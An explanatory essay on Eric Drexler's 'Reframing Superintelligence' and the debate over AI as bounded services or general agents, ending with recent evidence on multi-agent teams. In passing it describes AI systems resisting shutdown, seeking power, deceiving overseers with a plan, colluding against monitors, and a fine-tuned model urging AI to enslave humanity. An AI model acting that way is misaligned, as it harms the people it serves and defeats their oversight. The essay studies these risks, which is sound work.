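# Eric Drexler's "Reframing Superintelligence" and the debate over AI as services or agents

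## What did Drexler's report claim?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how AI might exceed human ability at every task without anyone first building a single, all-purpose mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of about 200 pages from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence would arrive as a growing pool of AI systems. Each would do a limited job, and one of those jobs would be building more systems. Drexler, who was known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote mainly for people who worked on AI safety, many of whom pictured advanced AI differently.

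### The single superintelligent agent

The statistician I. J. Good outlined that picture in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wondered whether the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

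Half a century later, Nick Bostrom (2014) asked in *Superintelligence* how people might build a "seed" AI, a first system able to improve itself, so that humanity survives the intelligence explosion. Drexler set out to answer a version of this story in which one agent rewrites its own program, and each rewrite makes it better at the next.

Theorists usually model this agent as a utility maximiser. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. For each action open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it followed this rule, so the rule looked like a natural fit for a very rational machine.

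The danger comes from two further ideas, which Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources, greater intelligence and their own survival. The sand-counting machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, because it could count more sand if it kept running.

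Drexler objected to using the utility maximiser as the starting point for thinking about AI. The concept began as an idealised human decision maker, and he thought the people who applied it to AI had removed the human values but still assumed that the machine would be a mind. Bostrom had urged readers to imagine a vast space of possible minds in which human minds form a tiny cluster. Drexler answered that minds of any sort form a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems. By the late 2010s, people could also examine where working AI systems came from and what people used them for.

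### From shared drafts to a report

He wrote the report as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. This origin shows in the report's forty loosely connected sections, whose arguments overlap, and in its table of contents, written mostly in full sentences so that readers can skim it. Some of the material is older. In a London talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write the ideas up.

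On 3 January 2019 Drexler presented his model at a workshop in Puerto Rico, with slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), and the institute published the report that month. In February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt translating, summarising texts and answering questions, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next word. Drexler finished his account of specialised services just before the field turned towards general models, single large models that people can adapt or prompt to do many tasks.

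Drexler had earlier made a similar shift in nanotechnology. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) notes that he came to favour "atomically precise manufacturing", a factory-like process, over self-replicating nanomachines. In both fields he replaced a self-contained thing that multiplies or improves itself with something closer to a production line. This may explain why the model occurred to him, but it isn't evidence either way about AI.

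### How services add up to general intelligence

The basic unit of Drexler's model is the service. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as an AI system that performs a task and produces a bounded result within limits on resources and time. The client can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for instance, the vision system serves the planning system.

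Drexler treats AI research itself as a collection of tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs, designing chips, testing prototypes and talking to customers. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires someone who can do everything.

Drexler argued that if AI will eventually automate any human task, it will also automate the tasks of AI research. By 2017 researchers had begun to automate some of this work, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to discover neural-network designs and better training procedures. People still had to define the space of designs to search, and Drexler expected that kind of human insight to remain necessary for some time.

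Automation then leads to recursive improvement, in which the results of research improve the tools that do the research, without any program having to rewrite itself. Suppose a research tool finds a more efficient training method. Developers use the method to build the next generation of research tools, which find further improvements faster. Drexler compares this with the AI research community of his own day, where the technology advanced even though no single person or machine was the "self" that improved.

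The remaining step is to count the development of new services as a service. Drexler takes general intelligence to mean an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities. A pool of services that can add new ones on request has that ability as a whole, even if each service is specialized. In Puerto Rico he summarized this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In the report he is stricter and defines the "C" and the "G" as equivalent. Drexler therefore says that anyone who thinks an AGI could do something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejects it as unfeasible or incoherent.

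The definition makes the pool general by stipulation. It doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a pool, or what resources it would need compared with one integrated system. The automation argument has a similar gap. If AI can do every research task, then a loop of services can drive progress, but perhaps one large system that does all the tasks could too. To close the gap, Drexler needs his separate claim that AGI agents would offer no compelling value. He defines an AGI agent as a single autonomous, self-modifying system with general abilities that pursues goals in the world.

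### A translation service, and a task that no service covers

Translation is Drexler's favourite example. A system takes in a chemistry textbook as a string of characters and produces another string in a different language. To do this superbly, it would need to know a good deal of chemistry, and for other books it would need history, philosophy and an understanding of human motives. Google's translation systems of 2016 had already acquired some knowledge of this kind from large, general collections of text. One of them handled twelve language pairs and produced similar internal encodings for sentences with the same meaning, whatever their original language.

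Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the text it is given, and its task ends when the text does. Drexler argues that more intelligence would improve the translation without widening the goal. A system can therefore have superhuman knowledge of the world and still do only one limited task. He leaves open how many other tasks are as clearly bounded as translation.

Suppose an archive wants an English version of a nineteenth-century chemist's notebooks, handwritten in a private shorthand, and no existing service can produce one. In Drexler's scheme, the request goes first to services that interpret requests and ask clarifying questions. The next step is a search for existing services close to the task. Drexler suggests representing both tasks and services as vectors, long lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie near each other. The cosine of the angle between two vectors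 measures how well they match. It is close to 1 for near neighbours and around 0 for two random vectors. The search would probably find services for recognising handwriting and translating chemistry texts, which a coordinating service could chain together.

The existing services still can't handle the shorthand, so the request passes to a development service, which might take the trained network closest to the task and train it further on sample pages. If that fails, a slower and more expensive service searches through network designs, training methods and data sets for something that works. The archivists describe what they want and judge the results. After testing, the new service joins the pool, and the next archive with the same problem pays far less.

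As evidence that the matching could work at scale, Drexler cited online shopping, where Alibaba was using this sort of near-neighbour search to recommend products across billions of items and customers. That is good evidence that the lookup is fast, but weaker evidence that anyone could predict from a vector how well a service will handle an unfamiliar job. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented at length under Shah's summary, raised the harder case of a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be. History offers little data for training such a service. Dai wrote that a general-purpose reasoner might manage the task, but that once it existed, it could replace many of the narrow services. Shah conceded that he could not say in detail how to build the forecasting service.

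### Learning and competence, description and prescription

Good and Bostrom defined superior intelligence by what a system can do. Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" conflates learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and a senior expert intelligent because she solves hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, she would still solve them. Learning and competence develop together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. Rewards shape a reinforcement-learning system during training, and the trained system then works without them. Each release can be a fixed system that engineers test before anyone uses it.

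Learning can then happen centrally, on pooled experience. N self-driving cars can collect a given amount of driving experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and every car benefits through an update. Drexler calls a service superintelligent-level if it is far more competent than people at its task, whether or not it is still learning. The distinction matters for safety because a system that stays the same is easier to predict. Shah thought this point missed the cases that worry people, in which a system keeps learning after release or uses an external memory to make plans. Drexler grants that developers can combine learning with action, but claims that they don't have to.

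Drexler offers the model as both a description and a prescription, and in his Puerto Rico slides he labelled it "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He claims that AI developers already build task-focused systems and that this approach can scale to superintelligence. He also advises developers to keep to it because it avoids the classic risks of a self-modifying agent. He considered the overlap fortunate, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures suit what they already planned to do.

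If laboratories turn out to prefer general agents, Drexler's description is wrong, but his advice may still be sound. It will be harder to follow, because developers will have to give up the agents they prefer. Ngo made a similar distinction, finding the model most valuable as a research agenda and less valuable as a prediction.

### Agents and the intelligence explosion

Drexler argued that AI research can reach superintelligent-level abilities without building AGI agents. He did not claim that agents are impossible, and he counted self-driving cars and many other useful services as agents. He wrote that AGI agents will probably appear unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to build them, and that advanced services would make them easier to build.

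Drexler allows for an intelligence explosion. In the first numbered section, he calls research automation the most direct path to one, and he foresees AI development at a pace that, "while readily controlled, has no obvious limits". He also warns that ordinary harms such as criminal misuse and economic disruption might arrive sooner than people expect.

Drexler did not think hardware would delay AI progress either. He considered a machine that cost $150,000 in 2017 and performed about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. For several tasks, he compared the share of the machine's capacity each one used with the share of a human brain a similar task might use. Speech recognition needed about a millionth of the machine. If it needs a thousandth of the brain, the machine has roughly a thousand times the brain's capacity. Drexler acknowledges that the brain figure is a guess, but his comparisons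 gave ratios between 10 and 1,000.

### The replies of 2019

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, posted his summary on 8 January and added that he expected a single agent, once someone could build one, to beat services at most tasks. In the comments, Dai, who had seen a semi-private draft of the report, asked why the world should get any "unopposed preparation". This was Drexler's term for a period in which strong services can build defences before a dangerous AGI agent exists. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler for months, published his comments on 12 January. He argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe and that weak ones would be hard to combine into anything competitive. In August the psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

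People disagreed about whether one integrated system would do the work better than many specialised ones, whether bounded tasks are enough to keep very capable services safe, and whether those services would arrive far enough ahead of AGI agents to give people time to prepare.

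## Would one integrated system outperform many specialised services?

Drexler expected specialised services to beat a single integrated system on quality and cost as well as safety. Companies, armies and hospitals pay for results, such as a car that drives itself or a well-designed spacecraft, and no single result needs every skill an AI system could have. Customers as a whole want an open-ended range of skills, but a service that develops new services could supply those one at a time, so Drexler saw no strong commercial or military reason to put them all inside one agent.

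### The case for specialists

Drexler took human organisations as his model. Adam Smith noticed that dividing labour helps even in making pins, and a modern corporation couldn't run without specialists. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because knowing one helps little with the others. Whoever runs a chemical plant has to coordinate all three, but needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. Drexler thought machine learning would follow the same pattern. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge.

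One of Drexler's technical examples was a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. Drexler took this as evidence that specialisation helps even within a task that looks indivisible. The example supports his critics at least as strongly, because the specialisation arose during training, inside one system, without any engineer deciding which expert should do what.

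Drexler also argued that a single AGI agent would be no less complex than a collection of services. An agent that could improve itself without limit would have to do the work of a whole AI research programme internally. One that could perform any task would have to do the work of every service, plus whatever coordinates them. The agent seems simpler only because all these functions are imagined as one thing. And anyone who assumes that a breakthrough will make the single agent possible could equally assume that it would help people build services.

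The hard case for this view was end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result and don't fix by hand what its parts do. Drexler accepted that the method had produced startling advances in game playing, simulated walking and neural network design, but he doubted that it would work for very broad abilities. If a single network had to hold a witty conversation, drive a car and do AI research, it isn't obvious what its inputs should be, or what score could train it well on all three. Researchers in 2017 were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games.

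Drexler also thought that separate components would make each application better. A driving system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A separate component that models human behaviour could learn how children act from other settings, and the driving system could use that knowledge. He thought end-to-end training was a good way to build such components, but a poor way to build everything at once.

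### Learned parts and designed parts

Shah drew the opposite lesson from the same research. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had overtaken systems whose structure people had designed, and he thought the same was happening in robotics. He agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power. But as computing power, data and model size grew, he expected integrated systems to replace services at one task after another.

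Drexler replied by email, and Shah posted parts of the reply with his permission. Drexler wrote that many people expect an AGI agent to be more integrated, flexible or efficient than comparable services, and that this intuition comes from "an illusion of simplicity". He added that flexible computation is useful for bounded tasks too, so services needn't be rigid. Shah agreed that a single agent hides its mechanism. But the vision and language systems Shah had in mind were complicated inside and hard to inspect, and they still performed better. Drexler's argument shows that a general system must contain a lot of machinery, but not that people must design it or be able to understand it.

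Ngo accepted that a general system would have modules, but objected to the requirement that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. He argued that people don't understand thinking well enough to choose the best divisions, so a system that learns its own should outperform one limited to divisions people chose. If Drexler dropped the requirement, the word "service" would lose its meaning. Each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other mind.

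Ngo gave the post he was writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept revising his impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding the ideas or, if one service did it all, what it would pass to a separate essay-writing service.

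Ngo had two further reasons to expect unification. First, people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once. Second, people pick up new tasks quickly. A system that could do the same wouldn't need retraining for every new job, and Ngo thought it would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. A commenter under Shah's summary suggested testing the first idea by training one network to play a Mario game and another to translate Greek, connecting their inner layers, and seeing whether further training strengthens the connections.

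Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine. Combining weak services for an unfamiliar job takes a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinator starts to look like the general system that the services were meant to replace. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. If so, the disagreement depends on how well such a divided system performs, an empirical question that neither of them could settle in 2019.

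The exchange helped Shah separate two questions. The first is whether advanced systems will be modular and transparent or opaque and well integrated. The second is whether an opaque, integrated system will have long-term goals of the kind that worried Bostrom. Shah disagreed with Drexler on the first question but was less sure that they disagreed on the second, because he thought an integrated system might well stay specialised in a bounded task. One system can therefore replace many services without becoming an AGI agent in Drexler's sense.

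A commenter called jvmncs pointed out that there are options between one integrated system and many separate services. For example, several services could use the same language model, some to classify texts, one to correct typing on a phone keyboard and one to translate. Each could send information about its errors back to the shared model, and training would then adjust the model to serve all of them better. This would look like a collection of services from outside, though it would be trained as one system. Shah broadly agreed, but said the shared representation would become more and more tailored to the services that use it, and harder for people to interpret.

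### Tools that become agents

The essayist Gwern had argued earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agent AIs would beat tool AIs both economically and in intelligence. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had promoted the idea of a tool AI, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent AI works out the best action and carries it out.

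The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous speeds it up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A human overseer who accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions therefore limits it to twice its present speed, however good the software becomes. People can also start to lower the quality of the work. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

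Gwern also argued that choosing actions well helps a system learn. The methods that train an agent to act can also train it to select the most informative data, spend longer on hard problems, look things up and improve its own design. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always just give advice instead of acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps.

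This is a strong case against keeping a person in every loop, but it bears less on Drexler's proposal, because his services can be agents. A trading program that acts in microseconds, for example, is highly autonomous but extremely narrow. Gwern and Drexler both cite a 2016 system by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le that used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern uses it to show how acting makes AI more capable, while Drexler uses it to show how a specialised tool can automate one part of AI research. Both readings are fair, because the experiment doesn't settle whether the designer and the networks it designs should belong to one system.

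### What general models changed

In July 2023 Drexler compared his report with the large language models that had appeared since. He thought the report's abstract model still fitted quite well. But he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general technology now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions. He wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument from complexity, because they showed how a single system could perform a broad range of functions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

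The development of large language models weakens more than the argument from complexity. Drexler had asked why one would expect a compelling advantage from learning radically different tasks in one system, and had concluded that broad abilities are best built out of focused ones. Developers instead built broad abilities first, by training large models to predict all kinds of text, and then narrowed them with further training or a written prompt. Shah was right about the direction, but the method wasn't quite the one Drexler had argued against, since nobody trained a network by reward on conversation, driving and research all at once. Predicting text turned out to be the common training task that Drexler couldn't see how to define.

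Drexler concluded instead that generality makes specialisation easier. If a short prompt can turn a general model into a translator or a medical adviser, people can still organise their work around bounded roles. This is a reasonable defence of services as a way to use AI, but in making it Drexler gives up much of what he had claimed about how people would build AI.

By January 2026 Drexler was more confident. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026), he wrote that compound systems with many components "have become dominant" and that orchestration, or coordinating them, had become central. He described the state of the art as a pool of resources in thousands of roles. In a supporting footnote, he quoted a February 2024 post in which Berkeley's AI research group observed that developers were increasingly getting their best results from compound systems. That claim is weaker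 than his, and it was almost two years old when he cited it. "Compound" is also a broad term, because a single general model that calls a search engine has more than one component.

By December 2026 the strongest AI systems were general models that worked as agents, sometimes alone and sometimes in teams. The general model is the integrated system that Shah expected, while the teams look a good deal like the coordinated services that Drexler predicted. People can measure how much working in teams adds.

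### Single agents against teams

Anthropic's research system, which the company described in June 2025, is a well-known example of AI agents working successfully as a team. A lead agent studies the user's question and starts several sub-agents, which search different parts of the topic in parallel, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. Splitting the work also keeps irrelevant information away from the main agent. In one of the company's examples, a sub-agent reads a customer's whole order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens (short pieces of text) that the main agent needs.

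The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that a team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. A language model graded the answers. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more computation rather than from dividing the work. Research is also well suited to such teams. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that they do less well on tightly interdependent tasks such as coding.

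A fairer test has to give both sides the same computing budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked independently and the system pooled their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned tasks and checked the results. In the third, agents talked to each other as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct conversation. The researchers ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks covering web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and terminal use. They gave every configuration of a task the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

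The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On web browsing, a team whose agents talked as equals scored 9.2% higher. On the planning task, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. These percentages are all relative to the single agent's score.

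Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to how teams share information. A single agent keeps one continuous record of everything it has seen and done. A team has to compress that record into messages, which lose detail and use up budget that could have gone on the task. Ngo foresaw a similar problem in dividing up the work on his post. The gains on financial analysis fit Drexler's account equally well, since he expected division to help where knowledge falls into loosely connected blocks.

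The agents' mistakes multiplied by 17.2 when they worked independently and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results. This is consistent with Drexler's view that independent checking is an advantage of services.

The most important finding for the long run is that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's problems. If that holds for newer models, each improvement in the underlying model leaves fewer existing tasks on which a team is worth using, and teams keep their advantage mainly on harder problems that divide well. The exact threshold is somewhat uncertain, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

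Neither comparison tests specialised models, because Anthropic's sub-agents and the teams built by Kim and colleagues all ran on general models. Testing a team of copies of one model, each with different instructions, can show whether it helps to split up a task, but not whether a model trained only for finance would beat a general model at finance. That last question is much closer to what Drexler claimed in 2019.

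### The price of specialisation

The remaining case for specialised models is largely about cost. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper that credits Drexler's model as a precedent, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. They argue that the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. Progress would then come mainly from systems that send each task to the right agent.

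Their example is a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a coordinator writes the summary. The team can do something none of its members can do alone. Kim and colleagues found their largest gain on this sort of work, but their single agent had the same tools as the team and could attempt the whole job. Their result supports dividing such work, but it doesn't show that the agents need different abilities.

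In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) had already framed the dispute in terms of price and efficiency. He called a service "lumpy" if it covers a wide set of tasks that would be much less efficient to split, and he thought the critics were predicting bigger lumps than Drexler was. He compared them to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Economists have since found that firms do better to make something than buy it when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to grow without limit. Hanson thought AI systems of much larger scope would likewise need more internal structure.

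The analogy is useful, but AI changes how hard it is to do work inside an organisation and how hard it is to buy it from outside. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange information very quickly, that they may be copies of a single model, and that one coordinator can deal with all of them directly. These advantages make a large organisation easier to run. They also describe shared standards that let agents from different developers find and use each other's skills, which makes buying from outside easier. Hanson's reasoning doesn't establish which effect will be larger.

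Training costs seem to favour one integrated system. A developer who has already paid to train a general model can adapt it to another job for comparatively little, so a maker of specialised models has to find some other way to be cheaper. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent work, lists the trend towards very large models, which only a few companies can afford to build, among the important questions he says little about.

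## Would AI services with bounded tasks be safe?

Even if general models do most of the work, people can give them limited tasks, and Drexler's main safety argument is about those tasks. He points out that Bostrom's reason for expecting agents to seek resources and protect themselves applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. A larger data centre next year would not help a system translate a document now.

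### Bounded goals and the search for power

A goal can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Around 1990 Minsky remarked to Drexler that a machine whose goal is to play the best possible chess could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler therefore wants tasks to have limits on time and resources too. He thinks most practical work already has such limits, because customers want results on time and at a reasonable cost.

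These limits weaken the incentive to seek power, but they don't always remove it. Shah noted that a bounded service would still have reason to seek power if doing so helped before the task ended. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, and the service can spend 10 minutes acquiring a second machine that doubles its speed. It would then finish in 40 minutes total. Acquiring the machine would lengthen a 15-minute job to 17.5 minutes. Longer tasks therefore make more of these detours worthwhile.

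Shah also doubted that a service would learn to break out of its limits, because its first attempts would probably fail and lower its score, so training would steer it away from trying again. Donald Hobson, commenting on Shah's summary, replied that an algorithm that got stuck so easily wouldn't be very intelligent, since people can work out an unfamiliar plan and succeed the first time. Shah's argument fits the game-playing systems of 2019 better than it fits general models, which can attempt many tasks that nobody specifically trained them to do.

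Drexler grants that an economy of AI services would show something like a drive for power, because people keep and copy useful software, and services acquire resources by selling their work. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a word for the way plants grow towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. The distinction matters for predicting how the system behaves, but such tendencies can still be hard to stop.

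### The planner and the overseer

Dai asked what would happen if someone told a planning service to cure cancer. The task is bounded because it ends when the service delivers a plan. But the plan could be to end cancer by causing human extinction, and to deceive anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan would presumably reject it, so Dai imagined someone in a hurry who sends it unread to a machine that carries it out.

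Shah conceded the point, but said that the dangerous subgoals were now "one level up", in the plan rather than in the planner. People can inspect a plan and ask for one that interprets their request pragmatically instead of literally. Shah couldn't say exactly why he thought this made the problem easier, and he agreed with Dai that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

Drexler would divide the job of curing cancer among multiple AI systems rather than give it all to one planner. In his account of automated medical research, some systems develop techniques while others run experiments, model biology or compare proposals. People oversee the funding, the experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, as laws and institutional rules already require. This is sensible advice about which tasks to assign, but it doesn't show that a planner asked to cure cancer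 would return a safe plan.

Drexler's more specific answer to the worry about deception is to reward a planner for the value its plan would have if the client accepted it. For example, a plan might be worth 10 points to a client who follows it, with an honest description having a 50% chance of persuading her and a misleading one a 90% chance. If developers reward the planner for results, the honest description scores 5 on average and the misleading one scores 9. If they use Drexler's method, both score 10 and the planner gains nothing by misleading her. The developers still need a correct estimate of the plan's value. Drexler also warns that competition for customers may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

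In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo accepted that developers could train many services to have bounded goals, but he doubted that this would work for an overseer, a service that directs the others. An overseer would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning ability and probably very long training episodes, because it would have to see complicated plans through. If it pursued a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve that goal.

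Ngo also expected people to lose their role in the process because AI systems would be more efficient without them. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice, and its owners might tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats, but expected senior people to keep control of strategy. He argued that strategic decisions usually leave time to think, unlike those in missile defence and financial trading. A system that can make excellent decisions can also give people excellent options to choose from.

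### Open agency

After large language models appeared, Drexler proposed an "open agency", which divides the work of the planner and the overseer among separate roles. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) explains these roles most clearly. If a company wants to build a factory, several AI models write competing plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry it out in steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Separate systems monitor progress and report to people, who can revise the plan.

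The AI systems in this scheme may be extremely capable, but none of them has to pursue the overall goal for the length of the project. A commenter on Drexler's original post, *The Open Agency Model*, suggested running each system in short sessions, clearing its temporary memory afterwards and checking that every input resembles its training data. These measures would help enforce the limits on each system's task, but would also make it harder for the systems to handle anything new.

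The scheme could fail if the planners, critics and monitors worked together against the people using them. Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history and interact repeatedly. It is much harder among many different systems with opposing tasks and no memory of earlier interactions, especially if a single critic can expose the rest.

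However, developers often fill several roles with copies of one general model, and Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. Copies may also make the same mistakes without colluding. Three critics that each miss 10% of bad plans will together miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but may miss the full 10% if the critics are identical.

Open agency answers Dai's objection only if people review the plans and can recognise a catastrophic step in a long technical document. Drexler's suggestion to reject plans that come with poor explanations is useful, but a clear explanation can also be wrong.

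### Race cars and general models

Drexler also argued that optimising a system for one task limits what else it can do, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, because the extra ability would use resources without improving the translation.

The argument is easier to test as a formula. Developers choose the system with the highest score, *Q* − *pR*, where *Q* is the quality of its work on the task, *R* is the amount of resources it uses, and *p* is the price they put on each unit of resources. Here are three versions of a translation system, with invented numbers and a price of 1:

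| Version | Quality (*Q*) | Resources (*R*) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic translation | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| With route planning | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| With knowledge of chemistry | 90 | 25 | 65 |

The developers drop route planning and keep the chemistry, because an extra ability is worth keeping only if it adds more to *Q* than *p* times what it adds to *R*. At a price of 3, the basic version scores 20 and the chemistry version 15, so they drop the chemistry too. If resources are free, the formula gives them no reason to drop route planning. Drexler suggested that developers could set the price to shape the system, regardless of what computing actually costs, and add a penalty for unwanted side effects.

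Training a general model on all kinds of text rewards whatever helps to predict any of it, and what the model learns from one subject often helps with another. Understanding how people deceive each other, for example, helps in translating a novel. Developers who adapt the model to one job usually have little reason to pay to remove the abilities that job doesn't need, so most of them remain. Drexler's argument still works for small systems built under strong cost pressure, but developers don't build the most capable systems that way.

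Narrow training can change a general model's behaviour outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for coding help with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of such questions, chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

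In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

The experiment shows that a developer can't assume training a general model on one narrow task will leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. It doesn't show that training a model on a harmless job makes it malicious. It also doesn't directly test Drexler's argument, because the training didn't penalize the use of resources.

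### Rational parts without a rational whole

Drexler argued that, mathematically, a system made of rational agents need not behave like one large rational agent, though many people in AI safety had assumed it would. An agent can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions trivially, for instance by acting only once, since a single choice has no other choices to contradict. And agents with consistent preferences can form a group whose choices are inconsistent.

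A small voting game shows this. Three services score three plans, and the system switches to another plan whenever at least two services score it higher than the current one.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Service 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Service 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Service 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Services 1 and 3 prefer A to B, services 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and services 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The system therefore switches from B to A, from A to C, from C back to B, and so on. A utility function for the whole system would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

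This proves that a system of rational agents need not maximise a utility function, though some such systems might. Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into a complete AGI agent, and that dangerous agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident. In a comment on Shah's summary, jvmncs conjectured that if developers trained a whole network of services together, the result would be equivalent to some utility maximiser.

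A system that maximises nothing can also do harm. Suppose two services manage rival fishing fleets. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 2 and the fish stocks decline. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each service earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both overfish and end up with less money and fewer fish than if both had held back. This can happen even if neither service aims to deplete the stocks and each one's task lasts only a season. Drexler expected perverse interactions between services to be routine, and hoped researchers would learn from experience how to deal with them.

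### Predicting human approval

Drexler proposed training a separate model to predict what people would approve of and using it to catch bad plans. The model could learn from news, novels, court records, advice columns and sitcoms, which all contain examples of people judging what others do. Volunteers could supply harder cases by trying to fool the model.

The approval model would take the planner's forecast of a plan's consequences and predict how people would react to them. It could therefore reject a plan to cure cancer by kidnapping test subjects, but it might approve a plan whose harm was missing from the forecast. Drexler thought the approval criteria might be fairly simple for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

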